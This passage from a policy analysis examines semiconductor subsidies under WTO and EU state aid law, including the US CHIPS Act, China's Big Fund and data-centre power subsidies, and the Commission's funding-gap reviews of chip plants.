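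But the result is less certain than this suggests. Kim also writes that there is at least a latent armed conflict between the two countries, citing their military exercises and threats over Taiwan. Latent armed conflict is on the 2019 panel's list. The United States could argue that a war over Taiwan would cut off most of the world's advanced chips and so threaten its defence more directly than a surplus of steel does.

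It could also reasonably complain that the exception covers action taken "in time of" an emergency, but a chip plant takes years to build, so a government that waits for the emergency will be too late. But if preparing for a possible emergency were enough, governments could justify almost any industrial policy. Lee quotes one of the GATT's drafters, who warned that countries might use security as a cover for commercial measures.

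The part of the exception about military supplies might suit some chip subsidies better, though no panel has interpreted it yet. Of the $8.9 billion that the government released to Intel, $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military, which fits the wording fairly well. A subsidy for a plant that mainly makes phone chips does not fit it, even if a few of the chips end up in weapons.

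### Does the exception apply to subsidies at all?

Article XXI, like Article XX, refers only to "this Agreement", and no panel has decided whether it covers the SCM Agreement. Qureshi cites the legal scholar Nu Ri Jung, who thinks Article XXI covers actionable subsidies but has a narrower role for export subsidies.

Qureshi would extend the GATT's national security exception to the SCM Agreement, arguing that the two agreements should be read together because the SCM Agreement develops the GATT's subsidy rules. Qureshi also argues that national security is part of a state's sovereignty, and that a treaty can limit it only in express terms.

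The WTO's other agreements count against this view. The agreements on services and intellectual property have their own security exceptions, and the TRIMs Agreement expressly adopts the GATT's. The negotiators evidently knew how to include a security exception when they wanted one. Qureshi's argument from sovereignty also supports the opposite conclusion, since governments used their sovereignty to accept the SCM Agreement without an exception.

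A panel may never have to decide whether the defence applies to subsidies. If it found no emergency, as the steel panel did, the defence would fail either way. And if the United States lost, it could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which currently cannot hear appeals, and leave its subsidies unchanged.

### Why China has complained but not sued

China objected to the CHIPS Act at the WTO soon after it passed. Kim reports that China accused the United States of double standards and a "Cold War mentality", and said the act would disrupt the global chip supply chain. Qureshi notes, however, that China's formal complaint in December 2022 concerned American export controls and did not mention subsidies.

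In January 2025 China's commerce ministry said that Chinese chipmakers had complained about cheap American imports of mature chips, the older types used in cars and household appliances, and that the CHIPS Act had given American companies an unfair advantage. The ministry promised to look into it. That suggested a countervailing duty, but the formal investigation it opened in September was an anti-dumping case against certain American analogue chips. Anti-dumping investigators look at whether a company is selling abroad for less than at home. They do not have to find a subsidy or calculate its value.

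China opened the investigation a day before trade talks with the United States in Madrid. In November the White House announced that China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of the truce. The investigation therefore looks at least partly like a bargaining tool, although the Chinese producers' complaint may also have been genuine.

Lee, like Fetzer and colleagues, attributes the lack of cases to fear of countersuits. That fear is probably a large part of the reason, but it does not explain why China challenged the clean-energy credits, since China subsidises that industry heavily too. The obvious difference is that the clean-energy bonus had a local-content condition, which the chip tax credit lacks.

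China would find it especially hard to prove harm in advanced chips. American export controls keep many of the best ones out of China, so those chips cannot take sales from Chinese producers there. The new American plants have also only recently begun production or have yet to start. South Korea and Taiwan might have a better claim to lost sales, but they would be asking a panel to condemn grants to their own leading companies, because Samsung and TSMC are among the largest recipients.

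Mature chips would make a better case. The CHIPS Act reserved $2 billion for them, and Texas Instruments, which sells many analogue chips in China, won a $1.6 billion grant in 2024. China could also impose a countervailing duty on mature chips, but only on those made in the United States.

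## China's chip funds and its support for domestic AI chips

If China sued over the CHIPS Act, the United States could respond with a case over the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), a state-backed fund that buys shares in Chinese chipmakers and their suppliers. China reportedly also has measures that steer data centres towards Chinese AI chips. These would be easier to challenge than the fund's share purchases, at least in theory.

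### How the Big Fund works

China's cabinet, the State Council, published guidelines for the chip industry in June 2014 that included plans for a national fund of 120 billion yuan ($19.3 billion), according to Digitimes. The fund has since raised money in three phases, each through a separate company.

| Phase | Year | Capital | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | About 139 billion yuan | Chip plants |
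| II | 2019 | About 204 billion yuan | Chip plants, equipment and materials |
| III | 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Chipmaking tools, design software and AI chips |

Nearly all the money comes from the state. The finance ministry holds 17.44 per cent of phase III, and an arm of China Development Bank, which lends in support of government policy, holds 10.47 per cent, according to TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024). MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024) reports that six large state-owned banks pledged 114 billion yuan for another 33.14 per cent. The other 11 shareholders include investment firms linked to local governments.

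The fund usually takes a minority stake. The company receives the money only if the fund buys new shares rather than existing ones from another investor. Phase I invested in the memory maker YMTC, chip-equipment makers such as Naura and AMEC, and SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). Cities and provinces often invest alongside the national fund through their own funds, and state banks lend to the same companies.

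Fortune (2024) notes that earlier efforts produced some prominent failures and corruption scandals. One chip venture in Wuhan planned to spend 128 billion yuan but ran out of money in 2020. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators opened a case against the Big Fund's president. The records of these cases might show whether officials overruled commercial judgement.

### Is the fund part of government?

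The leading ruling on public bodies is DS379, China's case against American countervailing duties on steel pipes, woven sacks and off-road tyres. The US Commerce Department had counted Chinese state-owned firms that sold steel, rubber and petrochemicals to the exporters as public bodies, along with state-owned banks that lent to tyre makers. A WTO panel accepted this because it thought a public body was any entity that a government controls.

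The WTO's Appellate Body rejected that definition in 2011, holding that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority. It relied partly on the private-body clause that had decided the Hynix cases. Under that clause a public body can entrust or direct a private one, so the Appellate Body reasoned that a public body must have some authority of its own.

A government's majority shareholding is therefore not enough to show that a company exercises governmental authority, but no law has to grant that authority expressly. An investigator may infer it from many formal signs of government control, together with evidence that the government has used that control.

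The Commerce Department had asked about the ownership of the steel, rubber and petrochemical suppliers but not about the other signs of control, so its finding on them failed. It had more evidence about the banks. The state owned almost the entire banking sector, the government appointed the chief executives of the state banks, and the law required banks to lend "under the guidance of State industrial policies". The Bank of China had also told investors that it had to consider government policy when it lent. The judges let the finding on the banks stand, though they left open whether they would have reached it themselves. The evidence mostly concerned 2005 and 2006, so a complainant would now have to update it.

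The United States has never accepted the ruling. In a 2020 report on the Appellate Body, USTR argued that an entity with governmental authority is already part of "a government", so requiring such authority would leave the words "public body" with no purpose. USTR would treat any entity whose resources a government can use as its own as a public body. It sees no reason why the rules should apply when a ministry pays a company a grant but not when a corporation wholly owned by the government pays the same grant.

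The argument about evasion is a good one. The judges answered that the clause on private bodies already deals with evasion, but the Hynix cases showed how hard it is to prove that a government directed a bank. USTR's test would also do less harm to ordinary state-owned businesses than it might seem, because a sale or loan on market terms confers no benefit and so isn't a subsidy.

Despite the ruling, the United States later won on this point in DS437, a case China brought over American duties. The Commerce Department had gathered much more evidence of how the Chinese state directs its companies, and in 2019 the Appellate Body rejected China's objections to the public body findings. One of the three judges wrote a separate opinion on several issues, according to Third World Network. USTR welcomed the decision on public bodies but complained that investigators would have to measure subsidies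 with "distorted Chinese prices" unless they gave even more analysis. China's terms of entry to the WTO do let investigators use outside prices if Chinese ones present special difficulties.

The Big Fund resembles the banks in DS379 more than the steel suppliers. The State Council planned it to carry out a national policy, and the finance ministry is its largest shareholder. The Commerce Department has sometimes used a five-part checklist for public bodies:

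- government ownership;
- officials on the board;
- government control over what the entity does;
- pursuit of government policies;
- creation by statute.

Public documents provide much of the evidence needed to prove the first and fourth. For the second and third, a complainant would want the fund's articles of association, the names of those who appoint its directors, and evidence that officials approve or veto particular investments. China could reply that the fund behaves like an investor. For example, Phase I began selling some of its shares in listed chip designers in late 2019, after their prices had risen.

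If the fund were not a public body, a complainant could use another part of Article 1, which covers a government that "makes payments to a funding mechanism". The finance ministry's capital might count as such a payment. But the claim might then cover only the ministry's share of each investment, or $174 million of every $1 billion that phase III spends. If the development bank's arm and the six state banks were public bodies, the amount covered would rise to about $610 million.

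### One investment under the private-investor test

In May 2020 SMIC announced a $3 billion capital increase for SMIC South, the Shanghai subsidiary that ran its most advanced production line. Phase II of the Big Fund agreed to pay $1.5 billion, a Shanghai government fund $750 million, and SMIC $750 million. SMIC South's registered capital rose from $3.5 billion to $6.5 billion, so all three investors bought in at face value. That price implied that the existing business was worth $3.5 billion, the amount its owners had promised to put into it.

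SMIC had many private shareholders and paid the same price as the two funds, which supports China's case under the private-investor test. Investors were also keen on Chinese chip companies. SMIC's own share sale in Shanghai that July raised more than 46 billion yuan, and its share price tripled on the first day.

On the other hand, no unrelated private investor bought into SMIC South. State-owned companies held large stakes in SMIC, so the price SMIC was willing to pay is weak evidence of a market price. The new production line was also bringing in little revenue, about 1 per cent of SMIC's sales in early 2020.

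If investigators conclude from this that the two state funds paid a fair price, there was no subsidy. If they conclude that private investors would have valued the existing business at $2.5 billion, then SMIC South would have been worth $5.5 billion once the new $3 billion was added. The funds paid $2.25 billion for a 34.6 per cent stake that would have been worth $1.9 billion, so the benefit would be about $350 million.

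Under a third method, the Commerce Department treats the entire investment as a grant, here $2.25 billion, if it finds that no reasonable private investor would have invested in the company at all. This method is hard to reconcile with the panel ruling on the EU's duty on Hynix, which rejected a similar shortcut for debt-for-equity swaps.

SMIC's sales in 2020 were about $3.9 billion. A $350 million benefit spread over ten years comes to 0.9 per cent of those sales per year, which is too small for a countervailing duty. A $2.25 billion grant spread the same way comes to 5.8 per cent. The Big Fund's other investments in SMIC could raise both figures, but each investment would need the same analysis.

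### Cheaper power for Chinese chips

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments had increased subsidies that cut the power bills of some of China's largest data centres by up to half. Only data centres running on domestic chips qualified, according to the Financial Times report quoted in Wccftech's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity*. The subsidies were offered by Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, which have many data centres. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were paying more for electricity because Beijing had banned purchases of certain Nvidia chips that September and the Chinese replacements are 30 to 50 per cent less efficient than Nvidia's H20.

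A chip that is 50 per cent less efficient than the H20 needs twice the power for the same work, so halving the power bill would exactly cancel the disadvantage. A chip that is 30 per cent less efficient needs 43 per cent more power, and half of that bill is about 71 per cent of what the H20 would have cost to run. At the full rate, the subsidy can therefore make Chinese chips cheaper for data centres to run than the H20.

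The same week, Reuters reported stricter government guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese-made AI chips, in a story carried by Free Malaysia Today as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Regulators had ordered sites less than 30 per cent complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. China Economic Review's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* adds that regulators would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

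Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and Reuters cites two. The accounts are specific and consistent, but they are much weaker evidence than the American tax law that China used in DS623. A complainant can challenge an unwritten measure at the WTO if it can prove what the measure requires. In a 2015 ruling on Argentina's unwritten import restrictions, the Appellate Body upheld findings based on company letters, officials' statements and press reports, among other evidence. Companies that depend on the Chinese government's goodwill may be reluctant to provide such letters.

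### Are these local-content conditions?

If the reports are accurate, the electricity subsidy is probably a prohibited subsidy. Local governments give up money or sell power cheaply, only certain data centres qualify, and they must use domestic chips to qualify. Data centres sell services rather than goods, but the ban in Article 3 concerns the goods a recipient uses, and its wording is not limited to recipients that make goods.

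China might argue that "domestic" refers to the company that designs a chip, not the place where it is made. The WTO ban protects imported goods, not foreign brands, and a chip that a Chinese company designs and a Taiwanese foundry makes is an import when it arrives in China. If the subsidy covered such chips too, it would favour Chinese companies rather than Chinese-made goods and might escape the ban. This distinction may matter little in practice, because American export controls have largely stopped foreign foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese firms.

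The rule for state-funded data centres would raise the same problem if the government funded a site on condition that it used Chinese chips. It would also conflict with the GATT's national treatment rule, unless China could rely on the exemption for government purchasing. That exemption, in Article III:8(a), lets government agencies favour domestic products when buying for governmental purposes, but not when buying for commercial resale or to make goods for commercial sale. China has not joined the WTO's agreement on government procurement, which would limit such preferences.

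Canada and India lost on this exemption because their governments bought electricity while discriminating against foreign equipment. China would not have that difficulty when an agency buys the chips themselves. The result would depend on who owns the data centre and what it is for:

- If a ministry buys Chinese chips for a data centre that processes its own tax records, the exemption very probably applies.
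- If a private cloud company builds a data centre with a city grant, the company buys the chips and the exemption does not apply.
- If a city agency buys chips for a computing centre and rents the capacity to businesses, the position is less clear, because the exemption's limits mention goods for commercial sale but not services.

When China joined the WTO in 2001, it accepted a stricter rule under which state-owned companies' purchases for supplying services commercially do not count as government procurement. The exemption would therefore not apply if the computing centre in the last example belonged to a state-owned company instead of an agency. This matters because state-owned telecoms companies run many of China's data centres.

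The main obstacle to a case is finding a suitable complainant. The companies that lose most from these measures, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, are American, but China could block a ruling in favour of the United States by appealing it. The United States also restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which would make it awkward for the US government to demand access for them. The EU and Japan could get a binding ruling through the interim appeal arrangement, but they have no comparable makers of AI chips and so have little reason to bring a case.

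### How large is Chinese support?

WTO members are supposed to report their subsidies, but 117 of them, or 70 per cent, did not do so in 2025, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Researchers therefore make their own estimates, which differ on how unusual China's subsidies are.

The OECD's 2019 study of 21 large chip companies found more than $50 billion in support from 2014 to 2018. It also measured the benefit from government shareholdings, including the Big Fund's investments. Counting that benefit, support exceeded 30 per cent of revenue at two Chinese companies, SMIC and Tsinghua Unigroup.

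In June 2026 the OECD (2026) published a much larger database, which covers 525 manufacturers in 15 industries from 2005 to 2024. Subsidies to Chinese chip companies reached nearly 10 per cent of their revenue in 2021 and 2022, against a long-run world average of just over 2 per cent. The database counts grants, tax concessions and cheap loans but does not yet count cheap share capital. This gap is modest for most industries, but it leaves out the Big Fund's support for Chinese chipmakers, so the 10 per cent figure is probably too low. Many Chinese companies also now report their grants as a single total instead of listing each one.

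Pinelopi Goldberg and co-authors found in their 2024 study *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* that China subsidises chips heavily but is not an outlier given the size of its market. They drew on the industry's history, a computer analysis of policy documents and an economic model.

Both findings can be true because they use different denominators. China buys a large share of the world's chips, but its own companies make few of them. China spent about $142 billion on chipmaking subsidies between 2014 and 2023, against $39 billion in the United States and $47 billion in the EU, according to a 2026 study by Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies*. Chinese companies account for 4.5 per cent of world chip shipments and American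 ones for more than half.

Relative to its own companies' share of shipments, China spent about 40 times as much as the United States. Relative to the size of their chip markets, China spent roughly three times as much as the United States and about the same as the EU. China buys nearly 30 per cent of the world's chips, the United States about 25 per cent and Europe about 10 per cent. These comparisons are rough, and the period ends before most CHIPS Act payments and before phase III of the Big Fund, so neither country's total is current.

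Dividing subsidies by company revenue is more useful in a trade dispute, because a countervailing duty also depends on the subsidy's share of sales. But this measure makes a young industry look heavily subsidised, because a new plant receives subsidies before it has much to sell. Dividing by market size is better for judging whether a government is spending an unusual amount to secure its chip supply. However, a subsidy that is small relative to a country's market can still help a chipmaker take sales from foreign rivals.

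The OECD also estimates that subsidies can explain almost 60 per cent of the market share that growing Chinese companies gained between 2005 and 2023, compared with 22 per cent for growing companies in general. The estimate would be useful background in a serious prejudice case, but it covers all 15 industries, and a panel would want evidence about particular chips in particular markets. Kennedy's study suggests looking for that evidence in older types of chips, where Chinese companies have gained much more ground than in the most advanced ones. It describes China's effort in the most advanced chips as a "disruptive failure", with SMIC at least two generations behind TSMC.

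In *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, the Chinese economists Zhu and Guo (2026) reply to the OECD with data on more than 5,300 listed companies. They argue that China's newer industries grow mainly on profits, their own cash and share capital, not cheap credit. This is a good reason not to judge chips by the experience of steel, and the OECD itself finds that technology companies get relatively little of their support through cheap loans. But some of the share capital comes from the state, so the argument does not settle how much chip companies depend on state support.

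### Tariffs and a joint statement instead of a lawsuit

The United States has dealt with older Chinese chips under its own law. The Biden administration doubled an existing tariff on Chinese chips to 50 per cent, with effect from January 2025. In December 2024 it also opened an inquiry into older Chinese chips, including those inside imported products such as cars and medical devices. It did so under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets USTR act against foreign practices that it finds unreasonable and harmful to American commerce.

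A year later the Trump administration concluded that China was unfairly seeking to dominate the semiconductor industry. It set an additional tariff at zero percent, which would rise in June 2027 to a rate the administration would announce at least 30 days in advance. The delay allowed the trade truce with China to continue.

To reach this result, USTR did not have to calculate a subsidy or prove lost sales, steps the SCM Agreement requires, and Section 301 does not cap the tariff at the value of the subsidy. In 2020, a WTO panel ruled against earlier Section 301 tariffs on China, so the new tariffs very likely break WTO rules too. The subsidies they respond to may also break those rules, but that is less certain.

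In October 2026, trade ministers from the United States and 14 partners, including the EU, Japan, South Korea, India and Mexico, signed USTR's *Joint Ministerial Statement on Addressing Structural Excess Capacity and Production* (2026). They named five industries of concern, including "Foundational Semiconductors" (older chips), and agreed to set up a working group for each to share data and explore joint action. Officials promised to hold a first technical meeting before December.

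The ministers described excess capacity as production that persistently exceeds world demand, depends on government support and would not exist under market conditions. This resembles the reasoning in the aircraft cases, where panels asked what would have happened without the subsidy. But the ministers did not say how to measure excess capacity, did not set a threshold for it and did not promise to limit their own subsidies. They did not mention China or the WTO.

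The statement was also a fallback. *美国纠集多国再炒“产能过剩”冷饭* (任 and 任, 2026), in China's state-run Global Times, reports that the G20's trade ministers had just met in Wisconsin without agreeing on limits to excess capacity. It quotes a Chinese researcher who calls the statement a pretext for protectionism and points out that many developing countries did not sign. Argentina, India, Mexico and Türkiye did, however. Some signatories also had a reason to please Washington, because they face an American tariff investigation into their own excess capacity (Law360, *US, 14 Allies Pledge Coordination On EV, Chip Overproduction*).

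China's commerce ministry replied on 9 October that governments should not politicise trade out of fear for their own industries' competitiveness. It said China would make a "necessary response" if the signatories used the statement to justify measures that damage Chinese interests (凤凰网's *美国召集14个经济体发布部长级联合声明，中方回应* (2026)).

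## The EU Chips Act and state aid control

EU governments agreed decades ago to let an outside authority approve their subsidies. No other major chip subsidiser has done so, and the October statement on excess capacity did not commit any of its signatories to it. Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans state aid that distorts competition and affects trade between member states, unless an exemption applies. Article 108 forbids governments to pay new aid before the European Commission approves it.

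In the past, the European Commission typically allowed chip subsidies only for research projects and the first industrial use of their results, according to Skadden's *EU Announces More Expansive Approach to Semiconductor Subsidies* (2021). In November 2021 it announced that it might also approve aid for mass production. It published its principles for approving such aid in February 2022, alongside its proposal for the EU Chips Act, which came into force in September 2023. National governments provide most of the money for plants. By July 2026 the Commission had approved 18 chip projects under these principles, with total aid of about €14.9 billion, according to its *Commission approves €659 million German State aid for four new semiconductor facilities*.

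### How the Commission reviewed the Dresden plant

The largest single grant so far is €5 billion from Germany for the European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC) in Dresden. TSMC owns 70 per cent of the company, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10 per cent each. The plant costs more than €10 billion, according to fDi Intelligence, so the grant covers up to half of that. ESMC plans to make 480,000 silicon wafers a year by 2029, mainly for carmakers and other industrial customers. DW reports 2,000 new jobs, which works out at €2.5 million of aid per job.

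The Commission first considered whether the plant would be the first of its kind in Europe. TSMC has made chips of these generations in Asia since 2015 or earlier, and GlobalFoundries already used a different type of transistor to make 22-nanometre chips for outside customers in Dresden. But no European plant open to orders from all customers offered ESMC's combination of features, and the Commission accepted this as enough, according to the European Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC* (2024).

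The first-of-a-kind test is easy to pass if a government describes its plant narrowly. In 2022 the Commission approved aid for a plant in Catania, Sicily, which it considered the first in Europe to carry out every step of making silicon carbide wafers with a finished top layer. In July 2026 it approved €353 million for a German factory that will make the same general type of wafer, this time counting the plant as the first of its kind because of its improved process.

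Next, the Commission checked that ESMC would not build the plant without aid and that the grant was no larger than necessary. In return for the money, ESMC promised to:

- take orders from any customer, with special access for small companies and universities;
- share unexpectedly high profits with Germany;
- invest in the next generation of chips in Europe;
- give priority to essential orders during a chip shortage.

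### How the funding gap caps the aid

The funding gap is the amount that would make a company financially indifferent between the subsidised project and what it would do otherwise. Suppose a chipmaker can buy 100,000 wafers a year at €1,000 each, or build a plant for €500 million and make them for €400 each. The plant would save it €60 million a year. Over ten years, at a discount rate of 10 per cent, those savings are worth about €369 million today. Building would leave the company about €131 million worse off than buying, so the government may give it up to that amount.

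The result is very sensitive to forecasts, many of which come from the company that wants the aid. If the company predicts a wafer price of €900 instead, the yearly saving drops to €50 million and the permitted aid rises to €193 million. A 10 per cent change in one assumption raises the permitted aid by almost half.

The European Commission's *State Aid SA.103083 (2022/N)* (2022) sets out the calculation for the Catania plant. STMicroelectronics (ST), a French-Italian chipmaker, planned to spend €730 million on the plant. Italy compared the value of making the wafers with the value of buying them over a ten-year business plan, using a discount rate of 9.9 per cent, ST's estimated cost of capital. The gap was €292.5 million, or 40 per cent of the investment, and Italy granted that amount. It is paying in instalments until 2027, so the grant is worth somewhat less than the gap in today's money.

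There is no fixed percentage limit on the aid. Infineon received €920 million for a €3.5 billion plant in Dresden, about 26 per cent of the cost, because its funding gap was smaller relative to that cost.

Italy must check ST's results with an independent auditor in 2025 and every three years after that until 2033, using actual market prices for wafers. If the plant does better than planned, Italy must recover money. This is a good safeguard against pessimistic forecasts, but outsiders cannot repeat the original calculation because the Commission removed the price forecasts and the value of each option from the published decision.

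ST also started work in January 2022, nine months before the approval. That casts some doubt on the claim that it would not have built the plant without aid. Italy answered that it had already put the money in its national recovery plan and that ST went ahead at its own risk.

### What a competitor can do

A competitor can ask the EU's General Court to annul an aid approval, usually within about two months of its publication. The company can sue directly, unlike at the WTO, where only governments can bring disputes, but it must show that the aid affects it. The Official Journal of the European Union (2024) lists the ESMC grant among the cases in which the Commission raised no objections, meaning the Commission approved it without an in-depth investigation. A rival such as GlobalFoundries could have argued that the Commission should have opened one.

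Scandlines, a ferry company, made that argument about Danish aid for a tunnel to Germany. In 2018 the General Court annulled part of the Commission's 2015 approval. The Commission approved the aid again after an in-depth investigation, and the court rejected the company's second challenge in February 2024. Lexxion's *Applying the Funding Gap Method to an Important Project* analyses that ruling. A chip plant could have gone through several generations of technology between the first approval and the 2024 ruling.

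EU state aid remedies are stronger than the WTO's. If a government pays aid without approval, a competitor can ask a national court to stop the payments. If the Commission finds that such aid breaks the rules, it must normally order the government to recover the money with interest. WTO rulings generally require a government only to change its behaviour in future.

### Why the approval does not settle the WTO question

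The Commission found that the ESMC grant would have a limited effect on competition and trade "within the EU". Under the SCM Agreement, a panel would look at harm to other WTO members, such as lost sales by chipmakers in China or the United States. A grant that has little effect within the EU can still cause such harm. *Germany* (2025), from the trade-monitoring project Global Trade Alert, classes a Commission-approved €128 million grant to the chipmaker X-FAB as "certainly harmful" to foreign commercial interests, though that label does not prove serious prejudice.

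The funding gap does not reduce the benefit under WTO rules, even if the grant only makes up for high costs in Europe. ESMC's €5 billion grant comes to about €1,040 a wafer over ten years of production at full capacity. If the wafers sold for €4,000 each, the subsidy would be 26 per cent of the price.

The approval may even help a complainant by providing unusually direct evidence that a subsidy would replace imports. In the aircraft cases, the panels had to reconstruct what would have happened without the subsidies. For Catania, Italy said in writing that ST would otherwise have kept buying wafers on the market. ST got between 50 and 90 per cent of its supply from Wolfspeed, an American company, and expected the new plant to cover 40 to 50 per cent of its needs by 2027.

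It would not be enough to win the case. ST's demand was growing quickly, so Wolfspeed might have sold it more wafers than before even with the plant running. Wolfspeed also went through bankruptcy in 2025 after heavy borrowing, weak demand and cheap Chinese competition, and a panel would have to separate the effects of those problems from the effects of the Italian grant. New York State had offered Wolfspeed $500 million for its own plant, which would have given the EU obvious grounds for a countersuit.

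In July 2026 the Commission found that three German recipients would not have invested *in the EU* without aid, but that the fourth, KETEK, would not have invested at all. The EU could argue that the first three would have made the same products elsewhere and sold them to the same customers, but it could not easily argue this about KETEK.

The EU also faces more legal risk than the United States, because it has promised not to block a ruling if China brings a case, and it publishes more of the evidence China could use.

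### Would the supply obligations help in a crisis?

Under the Chips Act, the EU's member governments can declare a chip crisis on a proposal from the Commission. The Commission can then order certain subsidised plants to make crisis-relevant products first. ESMC accepted this obligation and has since become an Open EU Foundry, according to Design & Reuse. The obligation does not make its grant a prohibited subsidy, because a duty to serve European needs first is nearly the opposite of a requirement to export.

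A priority order mostly moves chips from one customer to another. ESMC plans to produce 40,000 wafers a month, so an urgent order for 10,000 would delay a quarter of a month's production for its other customers, many of which are also European manufacturers. The delay is worth it if the chips go to hospitals or power grids instead of car entertainment systems. But a wafer takes months to process, and a plant cannot quickly switch to a type of chip it was not built for.

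The Nexperia dispute showed how narrow the power is. In October 2025, after the Dutch government had intervened in the management of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company, China blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packages there. European carmakers ran short of simple, cheap components. An order to ESMC would have been useless even if its plant had been open, because the plant will make more complex chips and the missing step was packaging. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the European Commission cites the case and concedes that "significant gaps remain" in the EU's ability to handle a shortage.

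### The revised Chips Act

That proposal, known as Chips Act 2.0, came out on 3 June 2026, and the EU institutions aim to adopt it by mid-2027. The first act was supposed to help double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20 per cent by 2030, but the share is still under 10 per cent. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) attributes part of the shortfall to a focus on giant factories at the expense of advanced design, packaging, materials and demand. The Commission's measure of market share also counts only the revenue of companies with headquarters in the EU, so output from a plant that TSMC controls may do little to raise it.

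The Commission wants to extend the first-of-a-kind rules to the whole supply chain, including equipment, special materials, circuit boards and some chip design. It has already started doing this in practice, since one of the July 2026 grants went to KLA, a maker of measuring equipment. It also proposes a top-priority project for a European plant that can make the most advanced chips, including AI chips, with pilot production between 2030 and 2033.

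The Commission has not said how much the EU will spend. Commission official Pierre Chastanet told a conference in June that "in Chips Act 2, money will be scarcer", according to Science|Business. Partly for that reason, the proposal relies more on stimulating demand. Public buyers of equipment for critical infrastructure could consider security of supply as well as price. This criterion is fairly safe under WTO rules if a Japanese or Taiwanese supplier can meet it, but much riskier if only products made in Europe can.

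### The Industrial Accelerator Act

The Industrial Accelerator Act, which the Commission proposed in March 2026, went further towards European-origin conditions. At a meeting of the WTO's services council on 4 June, China called on the EU to remove the proposal's discrimination against particular countries, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports that China objected to requirements on foreign investors in batteries, electric cars, solar power and critical raw materials. The requirements include technology transfer, shareholding limits, and minimum shares of local content and staff. China said they broke the WTO's services agreement and other rules.

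Naidu writes that the proposal copies the logic of the American clean-energy bonus, which a WTO panel ruled against, and that it has already drawn "formal WTO challenges". The comparison is reasonable, but China was objecting to a draft, and it did so in a WTO council, which does not start a dispute.

The Commission defends its policy by arguing that Europe needs its own industrial base because other countries can use its dependence to coerce it. In the Chips Act proposal, published the day before the WTO meeting, it describes its approach as "grounded in openness, partnership and fair competition". This defence explains why the Commission wants more European production, but it does not answer China's legal objections.

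The strength of those objections depends on what the origin condition is attached to. If a government agency buys goods for its own use, the GATT's exemption for public purchasing probably protects the condition. If a company must use European parts to get a subsidy, the condition conflicts with the ban in Article 3 of the SCM Agreement. If an investor must use them to get permission to build a factory, the TRIMs Agreement is the obvious basis for a complaint. China's case under the services agreement looks weaker, since the main targets are factories. Its complaint about technology transfer is also awkward, because in 2018 the EU brought a WTO complaint about China's own technology transfer rules.

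The EU could soften the conditions by counting goods from partner countries as European. Medinilla and Gomà argue in *What place for trade partners in the EU's Industrial Accelerator Act?* that this offer must also leave poorer partners room to build their own industries. Counting partner goods would make the policy less protectionist than the American bonus, which excluded even Canadian steel, but the policy would still treat Chinese goods worse than others.

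### Can prior review limit a subsidy race?

Suppose a chipmaker needs €2 billion to choose Europe over Asia, and Germany and France both want the plant. Without a limit on aid, they might bid each other up to €3 billion, and the extra billion would affect only which country got the plant. Limiting aid to the funding gap caps both offers at €2 billion. This saves the extra billion and addresses the kind of contest that Grossman and Sykes describe.

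The cap does much less to limit competition with subsidies from outside the EU. If the United States was already the company's best alternative and offers it €1 billion to build there, the European funding gap grows by €1 billion. In January 2024 the Commission approved €902 million for a battery plant that Northvolt planned in Germany, because the company would otherwise have built in the United States with American subsidies. The Commission's review can thus limit subsidy competition among EU members while allowing them to match subsidies offered elsewhere.

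State aid control also does not limit the number of plants or a country's total spending. Germany accounts for at least €6.7 billion, or 45 per cent, of the aid approved under the chip principles, and poorer member states cannot match that. The Commission promotes the European chip industry as well as policing aid to it, so it is not a detached judge. Its president spoke at ESMC's groundbreaking ceremony on the day the Commission approved the company's grant.

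EU governments submit their subsidy plans and wait for the Commission's approval because each wants protection from the others' subsidies in a market where goods move freely. The Commission can make a government recover unlawful aid, and the EU's courts can fine a government that refuses. Members also bargain constantly over budgets and laws, so a government that defied the system would be in a weaker position in other negotiations. WTO members have no comparable court or common budget, and many do not report their subsidies even after paying them. They could copy the funding-gap formula fairly easily, but they would also need a reviewer that could delay payment and get the money back.

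## Public support for AI data centres and computing power

Chip plants make goods, so the SCM Agreement applies to the aid they receive. Governments also support the data centres that use the chips, but these mostly sell services, such as training AI models or running them for customers over a network. The WTO has detailed rules on subsidies for goods but almost none for services.

### What governments offer

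| Form | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tax exemption | Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres | $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion in the 2025 budget year |
| Public land | Sites for AI data centres at four US Department of Energy facilities, chosen in July 2025 | No published value |
| Cheap power | Electricity subsidies in some Chinese provinces | Up to half the power bill |
| Loan | US loan of November 2025 to restart a Pennsylvania reactor that will supply Microsoft | $1 billion |
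| Loan guarantee | US guarantee of October 2025 for power lines in five states, partly to meet demand from data centres | $1.6 billion |
| Public supercomputer | JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, opened in September 2025 | About €500 million |
| AI gigafactories | EU fund for up to five very large computing centres, announced in February 2025 | €20 billion |
| Compute vouchers | Shanghai's vouchers for companies that rent computing power, announced in July 2025 | 600 million yuan (about $84 million) |
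| Redirected chip money | Letters of intent from the US Commerce Department to seven companies, July 2026 | Up to $874 million |

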